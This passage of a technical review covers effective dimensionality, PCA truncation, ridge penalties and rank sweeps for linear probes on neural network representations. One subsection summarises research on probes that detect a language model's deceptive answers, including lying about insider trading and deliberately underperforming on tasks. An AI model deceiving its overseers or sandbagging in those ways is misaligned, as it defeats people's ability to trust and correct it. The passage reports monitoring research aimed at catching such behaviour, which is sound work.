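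### What each extra component costs

The simplest way to treat directions differently is to keep only the first k components and fit least squares on those. Scaling each component to variance 1 does not change the predictions of a least-squares head. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of the scaled components, with weights $\beta_j$, plus noise of variance σ². Then $\beta_j^2$ is the variance that component j contributes to the target, and so the signal lost by dropping it.

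The head has to estimate each weight from n noisy examples, so each estimate has an error variance of about σ²/n. On a new input, that error multiplies a component of variance 1 and adds about σ²/n to the squared prediction error. Keeping k components therefore costs about kσ²/n, and discarding the others costs whatever signal they carried:

$$\text{error} \approx \sigma^2 + \frac{k\sigma^2}{n} + \sum_{j>k}\beta_j^2.$$

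For normally distributed inputs, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact expected error, which they credit to Breiman and Freedman for the case of fewer variables than examples:

$$\text{error} = \Big(\sigma^2 + \sum_{j>k}\beta_j^2\Big)\Big(1 + \frac{k}{n-k-1}\Big), \qquad k \le n-2.$$

The lost signal sits next to σ² because a head without access to the discarded components cannot distinguish their contribution from noise.

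With n = 2,500 and σ² = 1, a head on ten components has an error of 1.004 and a head on 250 has an error of 1.111 if all the signal lies in the top ten. Unavoidable noise accounts for 1 of each error, so the larger head's excess error is about 28 times the smaller's. If components 11 to 250 together also carry signal with a variance of 1, the larger head's error is still 1.111, but the smaller one's rises to 2.008. The two heads have equal error when that variance is about 0.107.

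The break-even point moves with the amount of data. If components 11 to 250 carry a signal variance of 0.1, the errors are:

| Training examples | Head on 10 components | Head on 250 components |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.12 | 2.00 |
| 2,500 | 1.104 | 1.111 |
| 25,000 | 1.100 | 1.010 |

On the same representation, a linear head does better with few dimensions at 500 examples and with many at 25,000. Roughly, a component is worth keeping if its signal $\beta_j^2$ exceeds σ²/n, which is 0.0004 in the middle row. This rule does not depend on the component's variance, which is the only thing PCA uses to rank components.

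### Task alignment

Keeping the high-variance components is a good policy only if they also carry the signal. *Task alignment* is the extent to which they do. If $w_j$ is the weight that the best linear head gives to component j before any rescaling, then $\beta_j^2 = \lambda_j w_j^2$, and the share of the signal in the top k components is

$$\frac{\sum_{j\le k}\lambda_j w_j^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j w_j^2}.$$

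For example, the six-unit layer with the spectrum (4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a k90 of 4. Suppose one task's target depends only on component 1, with a weight of 0.5, and another's depends only on component 6, with a weight of about 2.24. Both have a signal variance of 1, but a head on the top four components captures all of the first task's signal and none of the second's.

The first k90 components carry 90% of the signal if the best weights are equally large along every component, because the share of signal then equals the share of variance. This holds on average for a task whose weights point in a random direction. Expecting a small head to do well because k90 is low therefore assumes that the task is at least as well aligned with the top components as a random one. The assumption fails for Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature, which has about 5% of the variance.

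Belkin and colleagues show how much the order of the components matters. Their model has 100 variables of equal variance, 40 training examples, a total signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. A head that uses no variables has an error of 1.04. Suppose the signal of the j-th most useful variable is proportional to 1/j². If the researcher adds variables in order of usefulness, the model's error is lowest at 14 variables, where it is 0.119. If the researcher picks 14 variables at random, the expected error is 1.40, which is worse than using none. When the variances differ, PCA can match the order of usefulness if the task is well aligned with the high-variance components, but it can do worse than a random choice if the signal lies in the lowest-variance ones.

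### Ridge regression

Most researchers do not discard components. They add a penalty to the loss and let it shrink the weights. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Along component i, it multiplies the least-squares weight by

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda}.$$

This factor is close to 1 for components whose variance is far above λ and close to 0 for those far below it. The sum of the factors is the *effective degrees of freedom*:

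$$df(\lambda) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda}.$$

With no penalty, df for the six-unit spectrum is 6. It falls to 5.1 at λ = 0.1, 3.5 at λ = 0.5 and 1.1 at λ = 5.

The trade-off is the same as before, with a smooth cut in place of a sharp one. With enough data to estimate the spectrum well, component i adds about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda}\right)^2 + \lambda_i w_i^2\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_i+\lambda}\right)^2$$

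to the error. The left-hand term is the cost of noise, and its sum over all components is at most σ²df/n, so df plays the part that k played for the sharp cut. The right-hand term is the signal that the shrinkage removes.

A ridge head has an effective number of dimensions, df, but unlike k90 it depends on the penalty. For the 1,000-unit layer with eigenvalues 1/i, k90 is 473, while df is 46 at λ = 0.1, 239 at λ = 0.01 and 693 at λ = 0.001. The best penalty depends on the noise, the number of examples and the task, none of which are used to compute k90.

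The two numbers also respond to different changes in the layer. Take again the 1,000 uncorrelated units with variance 1, and set λ = 1, so that df is 500. Multiplying one unit by 100 moves k90 from 900 to 1 but moves df only to 500.5, because the other 999 directions are as easy to read as they were. Multiplying *every* unit by 10 leaves k90 at 900 and raises df to 990. (A researcher who tunes λ on held-out data would cancel this by choosing a penalty 100 times as large.)

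### More dimensions than examples

With a least-squares head on k components, the error grows without limit as k approaches n. It falls again beyond n, when the head switches to the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. This is the "double descent" curve. For k ≥ n + 2, Belkin and colleagues' formula is

$$\text{error} = \Big(1-\frac{n}{k}\Big)\sum_{j\le k}\beta_j^2 + \Big(\sigma^2+\sum_{j>k}\beta_j^2\Big)\Big(1+\frac{n}{k-n-1}\Big).$$

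In Belkin and colleagues' example with 40 training examples, a head on all 100 variables has an error of 0.667. If the variables are added in random order, no smaller head does better, so a researcher who doesn't know which directions matter should keep them all. A head on the 14 most useful variables has less than a fifth of that error. Belkin and colleagues also cite a result of Hastie and colleagues that the peak in error near k = n disappears if the head uses the best ridge penalty, so part of that peak comes from leaving the penalty out.

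Fitting noisy training data exactly ought to be harmful, since the weights then encode the noise. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it is not. Their answer uses two effective ranks, both computed on what remains of the spectrum after removing the top k eigenvalues:

$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1} + \dots + \lambda_d}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1} + \dots + \lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \dots + \lambda_d^2}.$$

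With k = 0, $R_0$ is the participation ratio and $r_0$ is the stable rank of the data matrix. Let k* be the smallest k for which $r_k$ is at least a constant b times n. Up to constant factors, the noise in the labels then adds

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the error, and if k* is not small compared with n, the added error is at least a fixed fraction of σ². The k*/n part is the familiar cost of estimating k* weights. The other part is small only if the *tail* of the spectrum has a participation ratio far above the number of examples.

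Two hypothetical layers show how little the usual measures help answer this question. Both have ten strong directions with variance 1 each, plus weak directions whose variances add up to 4. The head trains on 100 examples.

| | 4,000 weak directions of variance 0.001 | 100 weak directions of variance 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 14 | 14 |
| Participation ratio | 19.6 | 19.3 |
| k90 | 2,610 | 75 |
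| Participation ratio of the tail | 4,000 | 100 |
| Noise cost, ignoring constants | 0.1σ² + 0.025σ² | a fixed fraction of σ² or more |

In the layer with 4,000 weak directions, the fit can spread the label noise over thousands of tiny weights, whose effects mostly cancel on a new input. The other layer has only 100 weak directions, too few to spread the noise this way. The stable rank and the participation ratio of the whole spectrum do not distinguish the two layers, but k90 does. Here the layer with the higher k90 is better for a head that fits its training data exactly.

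The tail also has to be weak. To recover the signal, $r_0$ must be small compared with n, so the combined variance of the weak directions must be small compared with n times the largest eigenvalue. Bartlett and colleagues found that very few spectra meet both demands if the number of directions is infinite and the covariance is fixed. Eigenvalues that fall off as a power of 1/k do not, because they have to follow $1/(k \ln^\beta(k+1))$ with β above 1, which is just fast enough for their sum to be finite. The demands are much easier to meet with finitely many directions, where the leading eigenvalues can fall off exponentially if a small, equal amount of variance is added along many more than n directions.

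It is uncertain how far this carries over to real representations. The theorem assumes that the coordinates along the principal components are independent. Bartlett and colleagues say that this fails even for the linear approximation of very wide networks, and they leave the extension to deep networks as an open problem. For solutions that minimise a measure of size other than the sum of squared weights, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* reports that the outcome can be very different for Gaussian and non-Gaussian data. The effect also requires fewer examples than dimensions. A regression probe with 50,000 labelled examples on a layer of 4,096 units cannot fit noisy targets exactly, so each extra weight again adds about σ²/n to the expected error.

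### Learning a class from a handful of examples

Few-shot learning, where a head must recognise a new class from one or a few examples, gives the clearest argument for high dimension. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, tested the last representation of ResNet50, an image classifier trained on 1,000 classes, on 1,000 new classes. For each pair of new classes, they averaged the representations of the training images into one *prototype* per class and assigned each test image to the nearer prototype. This is a linear head whose weights are the difference between the two prototypes. The head was right 98.6% of the time with five images per class and 92.0% with one. With raw pixels or an untrained network, accuracy was between about 50% and 65%.

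They then derived the error from the geometry of the two clouds of points. For m training examples per class, the error on test images of class a is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

$$\text{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{S + (R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{m D_a} + \dfrac{O_b}{m} + O_a}}.$$

S is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, in units of $R_a^2$, where $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the clouds' radii. $O_a$ and $O_b$ measure how far each cloud extends along the line between the centres. $D_a$ is the participation ratio of class a's cloud.

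The participation ratio appears because it determines how much two random deviations from a class centre tend to line up. A prototype made from one image is off-centre by a random vector u, and the test image is off-centre by another random vector v from the same cloud. The head makes errors when u and v happen to line up. If the cloud has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the average of $(u\cdot v)^2$ is $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, and dividing by the square of the total variance gives $1/D_a$. In a cloud with many dimensions, u and v are usually nearly perpendicular, so they rarely line up enough to cause an error.

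The advantage of more dimensions shrinks as the number of examples grows, because averaging m images also reduces the prototype's error. Suppose two clouds have equal radii, with S = 0.3 and both overlaps equal to 0.004. With one example per class, the formula gives an error of 29% if $D_a$ is 16 and 16% if it is 64. With 100 examples, the errors are 1.4% and 1.0%. The error then depends mainly on the overlap $O_a$, which comes from the spread of the test images. More training images don't reduce this overlap, although a better linear head than the prototype rule could compensate for it.

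The formula agreed closely with measured errors on ResNet50 and on recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. It also accounts for some cases where few-shot heads are much more accurate on one class than the other, because they misplace the boundary when one class's cloud is much larger. For example, when distinguishing two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, few-shot heads correctly classified 87% of prairie gentian images but only 44% of plumbago images.

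A high k90 is not always desirable. $D_a$ describes the spread *within* one class, while k90 over a whole dataset also reflects the distances between classes. If the classes lie far apart along a few directions, the layer can have a low k90 and a high $D_a$. The other quantities can also outweigh dimension. Across the layers of the networks that Sorscher and colleagues tested, $D_a$ rose steeply in the early layers and fell in the last ones, yet the few-shot error fell more or less throughout, because the distance between classes rose sharply at the end. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) applied the same theory to brain scans and found that the distance between class centres explains why some regions of human visual cortex allow more accurate classification than others. In artificial networks, it found that dimension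 explains the differences in accuracy across most layers.

A different question about the same clouds has the opposite answer. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, review results on how many classes a layer of N units can hold if a linear head must be able to split them into any two groups. The number is about

$$\frac{N}{D}\left(1+\frac{1}{R^2}\right),$$

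where R and D are the radius and dimension of the clouds, here defined from the points that determine the boundary. With N = 2,048 and R = 1, the layer can hold about 205 classes if D is 20 and about 410 if D is 10. Low dimension helps here because the head has to place an entire cloud on the correct side, and a cloud that extends in fewer directions constrains it less. In few-shot learning the head knows only a few points of each cloud, and high dimension makes those points more representative. (Tyukin (2021), in *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route, proving that few examples are enough in a sufficiently high-dimensional space if the data are not too concentrated.)

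### The best size after pretraining

The calculations so far take the components as known. In practice, a network learns its representation from one dataset and a head learns from another, usually much smaller one. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) models this with a setup where the best number of components can be calculated exactly. PCA on $n_u$ unlabelled examples stands in for pretraining. The model keeps the top $m$ of $p$ components, and a least-squares head learns the task from $n_l$ separate labelled examples projected onto them.

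The inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, the *spike*, where the variance is larger. The spike may point in different directions in the two datasets. The target is a linear function of the input, with true weights w*, plus noise of variance σ². Alignment is the cosine of the angle between w* and the spike of the unlabelled data, so its square is the fraction of w*'s squared length that lies along that spike.

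Njaradi and colleagues derive the error in the limit where $n_u$, $n_l$ and $p$ all grow in proportion. This error has three parts besides the noise in the test labels.

- *Missing signal* is the part of w* that the head cannot recover. It includes whatever lies in the discarded directions and, if m exceeds $n_l$, the part of the kept directions that too few labels leave undetermined.
- *Leaked signal* arises when the discarded directions correlate with the kept ones. The head then gives weight to a kept direction for an effect that really comes from a discarded one. This happens if PCA has located the spike only roughly, or if the spike differs between the datasets.
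- *Variance* comes from the label noise plus the part of the discarded signal that does not leak. For m below $n_l$ it is this total times $m/(n_l - m)$, nearly the factor in Belkin and colleagues' formula, and it has the same peak at m = $n_l$.

The training error is much less informative because it never rises as the head gets larger. It equals the same noise total multiplied by $1 - m/n_l$ until $m$ reaches $n_l$, and is zero from then on.

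The simplest case has unlimited unlabelled data and the same spike in both datasets, so PCA finds the spike exactly and nothing leaks. Write B for the sum of the squared weights outside the spike. For m below $n_l$, the error on new data then reduces to

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + B\,(1 - m/p)}{1 - m/n_l}.$$

This expression either always rises or always falls as m grows. With more labelled examples than input dimensions, it is therefore best to keep only the spike when $n_l < p(1+\sigma^2/B)$ and every component when $n_l$ is larger. Suppose p = 1,000, σ² = 1 and the squared weights add up to 1. If the spike holds 90% of that total, the head does better with one component until it has 11,000 labelled examples. If the spike holds half, the switch comes at 3,000.

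PCA may not find the spike at all when unlabelled data is limited. With 1,000 unlabelled examples in 1,000 dimensions, the top component has a squared cosine of 0.75 with a spike of variance 5. For a spike of variance 1.5, the squared cosine is zero until there are more than 4,000 examples. Below that number, keeping only the top component would leave the head with a direction unrelated to the task.

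For a task that lies entirely along the spike, this produces three regimes:

| Unlabelled examples | Labelled examples | Best share of components | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Nearly all | PCA cannot locate the spike reliably |
| Many | Few | Few | PCA has found the useful direction, and each extra weight adds variance |
| Any number | Many | Nearly all | The labels are enough to estimate every weight |

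The change from the top row to the middle row is abrupt because the error has one low point on each side of the peak at m = $n_l$, and as unlabelled data accumulates, the one at small m becomes the lower of the two. The amount of labelled data at which cutting dimensions stops helping depends heavily on pretraining. For p = 1,000, a spike with variance 5 and squared weights that add up to ten times the noise variance, their formula gives about 4,700 labelled examples after pretraining on 10,000 unlabelled ones, and about 34,600 after pretraining on 100,000.

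A stronger spike or better alignment widens the range in which a small head does better. Less noise narrows it, because each weight is then easy to estimate. Njaradi and colleagues also find a broad region in which adding an unlabelled example reduces the error more than adding a labelled one.

They argue that most current systems belong in the middle row, with abundant pretraining data and few labels per task. Linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input through a narrow layer, followed the predicted boundaries closely when trained on the same kind of data. Nonlinear autoencoders departed from those boundaries when there was little pretraining data. When eigenvalues fall off gradually, the best size could also be intermediate. Probes on pretrained language models showed a similar overall pattern. Their reported gains are relative to an unpenalised head on all p components. A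 well-tuned ridge penalty would shrink many of the same weak directions, so it would probably deliver part of the gain without dropping any components.

In this model, the best number of components m depends on the head and its data as much as on the representation, and k90 does not change with it. With p = 1,000 and a spike of variance 5, the total variance is 1,004 and k90 is 900 for any task and any number of labels, but the best m can be 1 or 1,000.

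## What happens when a head sees only the leading components?

The most direct way to find out which components a linear head needs is to withhold some of them. In a *rank sweep*, the researcher freezes the network, runs PCA on the representations of the training inputs, projects every representation onto the top k components, trains a head on the resulting k numbers and measures its accuracy on test inputs. Repeating this for many values of k gives a curve of accuracy against k. The test representations have to be centred with the training mean and projected onto the training components, because a separate PCA on the test inputs would give the head a different coordinate system.

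At k = d the sweep has removed nothing. PCA only rotates the cloud of points, and a rotation leaves the length of every weight vector unchanged, so even a head with a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions as on the raw activations. (This stops being true if the researcher first rescales the components to equal variance.)

In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) examined all eight blocks of a ResNet-18 that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92.5% accuracy. For each block, they found the smallest number of leading components that let a head reach 90% of its best accuracy. Two or three were enough in the last three blocks. Across the second half of the network, the required components held only 20% to 40% of the variance, so a rule that keeps 90% of the variance would have kept more components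 than the task required.

Two or three dimensions can separate ten classes because of *neural collapse*. In the late layers of a trained classifier, all images of one class have nearly the same representation, so the ten classes form tight clumps that can stay distinct in a plane. A linear head can then assign each image to the nearest clump, as the prototype rule does in few-shot learning.

In the early blocks, however, a linear classifier kept gaining accuracy until it had every component, while a ten-nearest-neighbour classifier peaked at about 100 components and then got much worse. The low-variance components of those blocks therefore held class information that a linear head could use. Harley and colleagues warn against choosing the number of components by a 90% variance rule for this kind of analysis.

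### Wrong labels

A network's own training classes are an easy test, since training shaped the late layers to separate them. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) froze three networks trained on ImageNet and trained only the heads, to classify CIFAR-10 photographs instead, from 5,000 labelled examples. They then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones chosen at random and left the test labels correct.

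Before the sweep, they measured how much of the difference between classes lies along each component. With $\mu_c$ the mean representation of class c (after centring) and $v_j$ the j-th principal component, the class signal along that component is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{c=1}^{10} (\mu_c \cdot v_j)^2.$$

| Network | Width | k90 | Components that hold 90% of the class signal |
|---|---|---|---|
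| ResNet-18 | 512 | 205 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 191 | 9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,280 | 443 | 11 |

Ten class means around a common centre span at most nine directions, so the class signal had to be low-dimensional. The result is informative because those directions nearly coincide with the leading components, even though PCA never uses the labels. But $s_j$ measures only the distances between class means. A component along which all the class means are equal can still help a head if it is correlated with a useful component within each class, because the head can use it to cancel some of the variation in the useful one.

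The sweep used logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its scores into probabilities, with the same penalty on large weights at every k. Each accuracy is an average over three runs. The last two columns give the improvement in percentage points over a head trained on all components, for the best k in the sweep and for a control that uses random directions.

| Network | Wrong labels | Accuracy, all components | Best k | Accuracy at best k | Gain, top components | Gain, random directions |
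|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0% | 82.6% | 512 | 82.6% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 73.6% | about 60 | 79.0% | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 64.0% | about 40 | 76.7% | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 80.7% | about 400 | 80.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 70.6% | about 100 | 76.6% | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| VGG-16 | 40% | 60.4% | about 60 | 73.2% | 12.8 | 6.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0% | 88.8% | 1,280 | 88.8% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
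| EfficientNet-B0 | 20% | 68.3% | about 60 | 86.1% | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 49.0% | about 60 | 85.0% | 36.0 | 27.0 |

With correct labels, discarding components never improved accuracy. With 2,000 of the 5,000 labels wrong, the accuracy of a head on all 1,280 components of EfficientNet-B0 fell to 49.0%, while a head on the top 60 reached 85.0%, 3.8 points below the result with correct labels. The discarded components had mostly helped the head memorise the training labels. For ResNet-18, the gap between training and test accuracy was 21.7 points with all components and 4.1 points with the top 40.

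The random control projects the activations onto k random perpendicular directions instead of the top k components. It recovered between 41% and 75% of the gain. So a large part of the benefit comes from giving the head fewer inputs, whichever they are, because it then memorises fewer wrong labels. Choosing the components with the most variance added another 3 to 9 points.

In a second control, which matters more for anyone who wants to use the method, Wang and Zhang chose settings using 1,000 correctly labelled training images they had set aside. On EfficientNet-B0 with 40% wrong labels, the head with the fixed penalty and all components scored 50.2%. Choosing k raised this to 84.1%, and then also tuning the penalty raised it to 85.3%. Keeping all the components and tuning only the penalty gave 85.9%. The head with all components and a tuned penalty outperformed the one with a chosen k and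 a tuned penalty in all six noisy settings, by 0.6 to 2.7 points. The 36-point gain in the table therefore mostly reflects how badly the fixed penalty suited noisy labels. Shrinking weak directions with a penalty works better than deleting them, as the earlier trade-off between noise and lost signal would suggest. Wang and Zhang accordingly present the sweep as a diagnostic and recommend ordinary tuning for practical use.

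The effect is also smaller on a harder task. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so this design leaves only about 50 training images for each. With 20% wrong labels, a head on all components still did best. Keeping only the leading components raised accuracy by 1.7 points with 40% wrong labels and by 4.6 points with 80%, where accuracy was down to 19%. When the last block of a ResNet-18 kept training on noisy labels, heads on many or all components did best, though only one training recipe was tested.

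A sweep on recordings of human brain activity, a very different kind of data, supports the point about tuning. *State of Mind* (2026) refits a head on the top k of 2,048 dimensions, selecting a ridge penalty each time, and reports no peak at an intermediate k. On the two main tasks, 12 components recovered half of the full head's score and 48 recovered 80%. Recovering 90% took 96 components on one task and 128 on the other. Random directions did much worse here, as 32 of them scored 1.5%, against 4.0% for the top 32 components.

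### How the best k moves

Njaradi and colleagues' theory predicts that the best number of components depends on the amounts of pretraining data and labelled data. They tested this on real networks using Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. Later checkpoints had been trained on more text.

Njaradi and colleagues studied the final layer of the 70-million-parameter model, which has 512 units, at ten checkpoints between step 2 and step 143,000. They computed principal components from the model's pretraining text, then trained heads on the leading k components to tell whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (the SST-2 task). They tried 14 values of k from 2 to 512 and varied the number of labelled sentences from 100 to 67,349.

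With 2,000 labels, accuracy peaked at an intermediate number of components, k, and this best k fell as pretraining went on. With the full set of labels, accuracy rose up to k = 512. Both results agree with the theory. With only about 100 labels, the best k was high again and varied a lot between runs. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to a weak match between the task and the dominant directions of the pretraining text. When they computed the components from the labelled sentences instead, the best k was larger and depended less on the checkpoint.

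They also report that choosing k always matched or beat using the full representation. This was almost guaranteed, because the candidates include all 512 components and the best candidate for each run is the one with the highest accuracy on the same 872 sentences used to report the result. An accuracy of 80% on 872 sentences has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the best of 14 candidates will look a little better than it is. The pattern of the gains is better evidence, because the gains were largest at small and intermediate label counts, as the theory predicts. The heads used a fixed, weak penalty, and in Njaradi and colleagues' own calculations a stronger ridge penalty shrinks the range of conditions in which cutting components helps.

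They then extended the experiment to the nine tasks of GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and corrupted the training labels. In the classification tasks, they replaced each label chosen for corruption with one drawn at random from all the classes. In a two-class task, about half of the redrawn labels are correct by chance, so redrawing 80% of the labels makes about 40% of them wrong. This table gives the average best k for the 70-million-parameter model on five of the tasks, along with the mean over all nine. The components were computed from the labelled data.

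| Task | No labels redrawn | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 364 | 352 | 306 | 227 |
| SST-2 (is the review positive?) | 273 | 244 | 199 | 106 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 113 | 86 | 90 | 104 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 17 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 8 | 11 | 16 | 35 |
| Mean of nine tasks | 185 | 165 | 138 | 98.5 |

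Noisier labels favour fewer components on average. In a larger Pythia model with 1,024 units, the mean best k fell from 321 to 147. WNLI shows the opposite, but its best k is close to meaningless because it has just 634 training examples and its test sentences often repeat training sentences with the opposite label. The best k varies as much between tasks as it does with noise. MNLI and RTE are nearly the same task, tested on the same network, yet their best k differs by a factor of three, probably because MNLI has far more labelled examples.

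### What a variance threshold misses

As in the theory, k90 stays the same along each row of that table while the best k changes. This is also true of the image networks. EfficientNet-B0 has a k90 of 443 on the CIFAR-10 images, but its best k is 1,280 when the labels are correct and about 60 when 40% of them are wrong. A sweep over k can identify the components that improve accuracy for a particular head and training set, which no variance threshold can do.

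These examples might suggest that a threshold is at least safe, since k90 was larger than the number of components the noisy heads needed. It isn't. *H-Probes* (2026) studied a language model that had to find paths through tree diagrams, and trained probes to recover the shape of the tree from its activations. Ten components held about 90% of the variance in most layers. But the correlation between the probe's output and the true structure improved substantially between 10 and 50 components, so a researcher who stopped at k90 would have underestimated what the layers represent. (The larger subspace had a cost for a different purpose. When the researchers deleted it from the model, the effect on the model's answers was less specific to the task.)

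Tasks with subtle distinctions can also need the weak components. Kumar, Karhana and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing frozen image representations for a logistic-regression head (*Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited*, 2026). On a dataset of 200 bird species with about 30 training images each, every reduction, including PCA, did worse than the full representation on all six networks, by 1.2 to 7.1 points. On two datasets with coarser categories, linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find directions that separate the class means, beat the full representation in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 4.5 points. All the heads had the same penalty, so tuning it might have removed some of that advantage, as it did for Wang and Zhang.

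The most extreme failure comes from multilingual language models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, recorded the activations of 21 models on the same sentences in ten languages and counted the components needed for 98% of the variance. In some layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, two components were enough, out of a thousand or more dimensions. They then trained one probe to identify the language from the components within the 98% threshold and another to identify it from the rest. At those layers, the first probe was at chance (10%) and the second reached 96% to 99% accuracy.

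The two dominant components are probably the massive activations that Delisle and Tan found in Qwen models. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, since the same models stood out at 90%. The failure also affects a published measure of how much a model shares its representations between languages, which first applies PCA with a 98% threshold. Holmström and colleagues show that in these layers PCA leaves a plane that no longer distinguishes the languages, so the measure indicates heavy sharing.

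Information about a model's own training can also be missing from the leading components. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), a linear probe could distinguish, from a language model's activations, which of two sets of training data the model had learned more recently. Plotted on the top two principal components, the two sets overlapped completely. The paper concludes that the signal lies in low-variance directions, but the plot is weak evidence for that, because the two components together hold less than 13% of the variance and the signal could lie in the third. Training the probe on increasing numbers of leading components would settle the question.

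Some studies find that a few dozen components are enough. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) varied the number of components, k, from 4 to 64, and the best accuracy across layers changed by at most 5 points for each of its main targets. It did not test values above 64, so it gives little evidence about what the remaining components would add.

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compares the top 64 components with the full representation and finds almost no difference. However, its head was a difference-of-means probe, which uses the difference between the two class means as its weight vector. For two classes of equal size, the means can differ by at most $2\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ along a component with variance $\lambda_j$. A weak component therefore gets a small weight, which multiplies small activations, so it barely affects the score however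 well it separates the classes. A logistic-regression head can give the same component a large weight, yet the study uses the difference-of-means result to justify keeping only 64 components for its logistic probes.

It also argues that little variance can remain after component 64, because that component explains well under 1% of the total. This doesn't follow. In the 1,000-unit layer with eigenvalues 1/i, the 64th component explains 0.2% of the variance, and the 936 components after it together explain 37%.

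### When the test data come from somewhere else

All the sweeps so far test the head on data like its training data. Probes that monitor language models often have to work on text unlike their training data. A head restricted to a few directions might do better on such text because it has fewer accidental cues to rely on.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this with probes that detect deceptive answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each probe on 231 answers, left after removing ambiguous ones, from role-playing scenarios in which the model had a chance to lie. They tested it on three other situations: the model acts as a trader and reports on its use of inside information, it has to confirm that it did not use any, and it deliberately underperforms on certain tasks. They measured AUROC, the probability that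 the probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| | Trading report | Trading confirmation | Underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on role-play, full representation | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Probe trained on the test situation, top 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The second row shows that the top 100 components of the role-play data contain nearly all the information a probe needs in each situation, but the role-play probe weights them badly. To see whether some subset would transfer, Yoo and Skapars built one greedily, adding whichever component most improved the AUROC in the new situation but always training the weights on role-play. Between 8 and 15 components were enough to come close to the second row on the trading report and on underperformance, with AUROC gains of 0.22 and 0.23 over the full representation.

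Taking the same number of top components by variance matched greedy selection only on the trading confirmation task, which was easy for every method. Greedy selection mostly chose components far down the spectrum. For trading confirmation, it chose numbers 28, 32, 53, 71, 77, 81 and 86. Across the three situations, a top-k cut of the same size would have kept only 3 of the 35 entries in the published lists.

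The greedy probe needs labelled examples from the new situation, so it is an upper limit and not a usable method. Yoo and Skapars also tried a version that needs no such examples. They had a language model describe what each component responds to in the role-play data and rate how likely it was to signal deception elsewhere, then kept the 19 components with the top rating. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the trading report, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on underperformance. All these results come from one layer of one model and one training set.

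A broader study gives less reason to expect that small subsets will transfer. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Each sparse probe used a small set of sparse autoencoder latents, usually 16 or 128, chosen because they differed most between the two classes. The other methods included logistic regression on the full activations with a tuned penalty, and PCA followed by logistic regression with k chosen on validation data. Adding the sparse probes to these methods gave no consistent improvement when labels were scarce or the classes unbalanced. With wrong labels, and on eight tasks whose test data differed from the training data, the sparse probes did worse on average than tuned logistic regression in a direct comparison.

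The two studies are compatible because Yoo and Skapars chose their best subsets using labels from the new situation, while Kantamneni and colleagues had only training labels. But a rank sweep would also have missed those subsets, because it tests the top k components together. To include every component on the greedy lists, it would have to keep the top 97 for the trading report and the top 86 for each of the other two, including dozens that the greedy search left out.

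## Does effective dimensionality predict accuracy on the task a network was trained for?

A rank sweep compares heads trained on the same network. Some researchers also claim that effective dimensionality, computed once per network and without labels, predicts which networks will be more accurate on new data. If so, researchers could choose between networks without a labelled test set. Two studies of ImageNet classifiers found that effective dimensionality was related to accuracy, but the relationship was positive in one study and negative in the other.

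### Intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer

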